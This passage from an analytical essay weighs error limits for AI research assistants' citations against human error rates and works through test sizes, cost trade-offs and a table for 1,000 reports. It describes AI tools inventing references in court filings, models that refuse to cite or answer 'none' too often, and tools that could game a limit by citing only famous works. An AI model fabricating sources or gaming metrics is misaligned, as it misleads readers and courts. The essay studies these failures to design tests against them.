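The human rate is the wrong benchmark for errors that software can easily prevent. An assistant can look up every reference before showing it, so a reasonable limit would be one nonexistent reference in 10,000, stricter than the roughly one in 4,000 that Xu and colleagues found in conference papers from before 2025. The exact limit matters less than having the assistant take each reference from a database record and label any it can't find. If labeling weren't allowed, developers would have a reason to make their tools omit real sources that databases lack, such as internal reports and old cases.

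If the assistant has the full text of a source, it can search for each quotation and remove the quotation marks when the search fails, so the limit on misquotations from those sources can be zero. For retracted work, the assistant can check both PubMed and the Retraction Watch database each time it answers, since each lists retractions that the other lacks. It should be at fault only for citing work that one of them already listed as retracted.

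A tester must check about 30,000 citations and find no errors to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in 10,000. That is practical for these errors because software can check nearly all the citations, and people need to look only at the references it can't match.

Wrong initials or volume numbers are also easy to prevent, but most do little harm. A rule requiring that a reader can find the work from the reference would be enough. Page numbers in legal citations deserve more care, because a wrong one may force a judge to search a long opinion for the cited passage.

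Deciding whether a source supports a claim takes judgement, and no lookup will bring that error rate close to zero. The human error rate is a sensible starting point for a limit, which in medicine would be 8% for major quotation errors. Other fields need their own human rates, and law doesn't have one yet. The test should use what the reader will receive, which is raw output for someone asking a medical question at home and checked work for a law firm's client. Distinguishing a tool with a true error rate of 4% from one at the 8% limit would take about 300 citations, or perhaps twice that if errors cluster.

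An 8% limit is lenient. It reflects what busy authors and editors have let through, and no one would choose it as a target.

### Arguments for a stricter limit than the human rate

A scholar writes a few papers a year and an AI system can write millions of reports, but this difference in volume alone doesn't justify requiring a lower error rate from AI. If an AI report replaces one that a person would have written, equal error rates mean equal numbers of errors. Volume matters when it grows and the capacity to check doesn't. Suppose a court's staff can check 500 citations a week and catch every error in them. If filings grow to 1,000 citations a week with an 8% error rate, the 500 unchecked ones will contain about 40 errors. Courts are in roughly this position now that people without lawyers can file long briefs.

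If 1,000 people each research the same question and each has an independent 8% chance of getting it wrong, about 80 will be wrong, and the others may correct them. If they all use one AI system that gives everyone the same answer, there is an 8% chance that all 1,000 will be wrong. The expected number of errors is the same, but asking that system again would not expose the error.

It is unclear how often models repeat the same citation error to different users. Models rarely invent the same title twice, so fabricated references should mostly differ between users. Misreadings may be more consistent. Demir gives one example, picked to illustrate the problem, in which six language models from five companies all chose the same wrong holding for a case. Demir also halved the best language model's wrong citations by accepting its answers only when a different kind of model agreed, so different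 systems' errors overlap only in part. But a developer who learns of a repeated error can fix it for everybody.

*Fluency.* The court in *Noland* noted that AI fabrications are hard to notice because the text is grammatical and presented as fact. If readers catch half of the errors in a person's work but only a quarter of those in an AI system's, the AI system needs a lower initial rate *r* to do equally well:

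*r* × 0.75 = 8% × 0.5, so *r* ≈ 5.3%.

The logic is sound, but both catch rates are made up. Readers might even be more suspicious of AI, since most of the AI users in Xu and colleagues' survey said they always looked up the references it gave them.

A person who writes a report by hand has usually opened at least some of the sources, but someone who generates one in five minutes may leave all the checking to the reader. The courts in both California cases said they had spent considerable time tracking down false citations, and Mostafavi's $10,000 went to the court for that reason. This is a strong argument for making signers check their work, but a weaker one for requiring a lower error rate from the tool, because a judge who doesn't trust the signer has to check every citation even at a 4% error rate.

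Together these arguments justify a limit below 8% for tools whose output goes to courts or to readers who can't check it, but they don't determine how far below. A limit of half the human rate would be a reasonable first step, since it would offset a doubling in volume.

### What strict limits would cost

People without lawyers or university libraries have the most to lose if a strict standard keeps useful tools off the market. *SB 574* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, acknowledges that generative AI could "accelerate access to justice". Without AI, a tenant facing eviction often files a brief with no case law, so a tool that misreads one case in ten may still leave the tenant better off.

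A tool that invents cases serves the same tenant badly. People without lawyers account for about 60% of the US cases on Charlotin's list, UNC Law Library reports. The rules in Florida and Denver apply to them too, and either court can dismiss a case over a bad citation. They are also the least able to pay for a database to check citations. Concern for access is therefore a reason to be flexible about how well sources support claims, but strict about whether the sources exist, where a strict limit adds little to the price of the tool.

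Strict limits could also push AI systems towards citing less. When Naboulsi told models that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, the share of answers with any citation fell by more than half. Demir's experiment shows the trade-off in numbers. In the 1,670 items with no correct holding, the cautious model Jev picked a wrong one about 129 fewer times than Gemini 3.8 Flash. But in the 3,644 items that did have a correct holding, it answered "none" at least 663 more times. On these two counts alone, Jev's caution pays off only if a wrong citation costs at least

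663 / 129 ≈ 5

times as much as an unnecessary "none". (Jev's caution probably also prevented some wrong picks among the 3,644, which would lower that figure.) Demir knows of no estimate of the real cost ratio for legal research. For a lawyer facing a $10,000 fine, five seems low. For a student looking for background reading, it seems high.

Developers might also meet an error limit by having their tools cite only famous works. Suppose an assistant misreports 2% of famous papers and 12% of obscure ones. If it cites equal numbers of each, its error rate is 7%. If it drops the obscure papers, the rate falls to 2%, although it reads papers no more accurately and its users miss newer or more specialised research. A test can prevent this by using a fixed set of questions, including some that require obscure sources, and scoring how many of the needed sources the assistant finds.

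### A thousand reports

Suppose an organisation commissions 1,000 reports with 40 citations each, or 40,000 citations. The table applies the human and AI rates from earlier sections and the limits suggested above.

| Error | At human rates | At AI rates | At the suggested limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated reference | 10 | 1,200 to 5,320, with search | 4 |
| Misquotation | At least 48 | No usable rate | 0 where the full text is available |
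| Retracted work | 18 | No usable rate | Close to 0 without a warning |
| Quotation error, major or minor | 6,760 | About 12,000 | None set |
| Major quotation error | 3,200 | Not measured separately | 3,200, or 1,600 at half the human rate |
| Bibliographic error | 15,200 | About 19,600 | None, if readers can find the work |

These numbers are rough because the human rates are for finished work, the AI rates are for raw output, and the 12,000 figure comes from a deliberately hard test.

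A near-zero limit on fabrication would settle some of the argument about severity. Take an assistant that makes half as many major quotation errors as people, 1,600 instead of 3,200, but invents 1,200 references. If an invented reference does *w* times as much harm as a major quotation error, the assistant does less harm than people when

1,600 + 1,200*w* < 3,200 + 10*w*,

that is, when *w* is below about 1.3. Jim Miller, who considers misreporting a real source much worse than inventing one, would accept this assistant. Anyone who thinks an invented source is twice as bad would reject it. If the same assistant invented only four references, it would do less harm than people at every value of *w*, and both sides could accept it.

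The two errors also take very different amounts of time to find. Looking up 40,000 references by hand, at a minute each, would take about 670 hours. If only ten were fabricated, that is 67 hours for each one found, so this check is better done by software. Checking whether all 40,000 sources support their claims, at ten minutes each, would take about 6,700 hours. At the human error rate, this would uncover about 3,200 major errors, or one every two hours.

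Few readers will check every citation in a report, and even at half the human error rate, the average report would have 1.6 major quotation errors. But a reader can check the four citations that matter most to a decision in 40 minutes. At a 4% error rate, there would be about a 15% chance that at least one of those four sources didn't support its claim.
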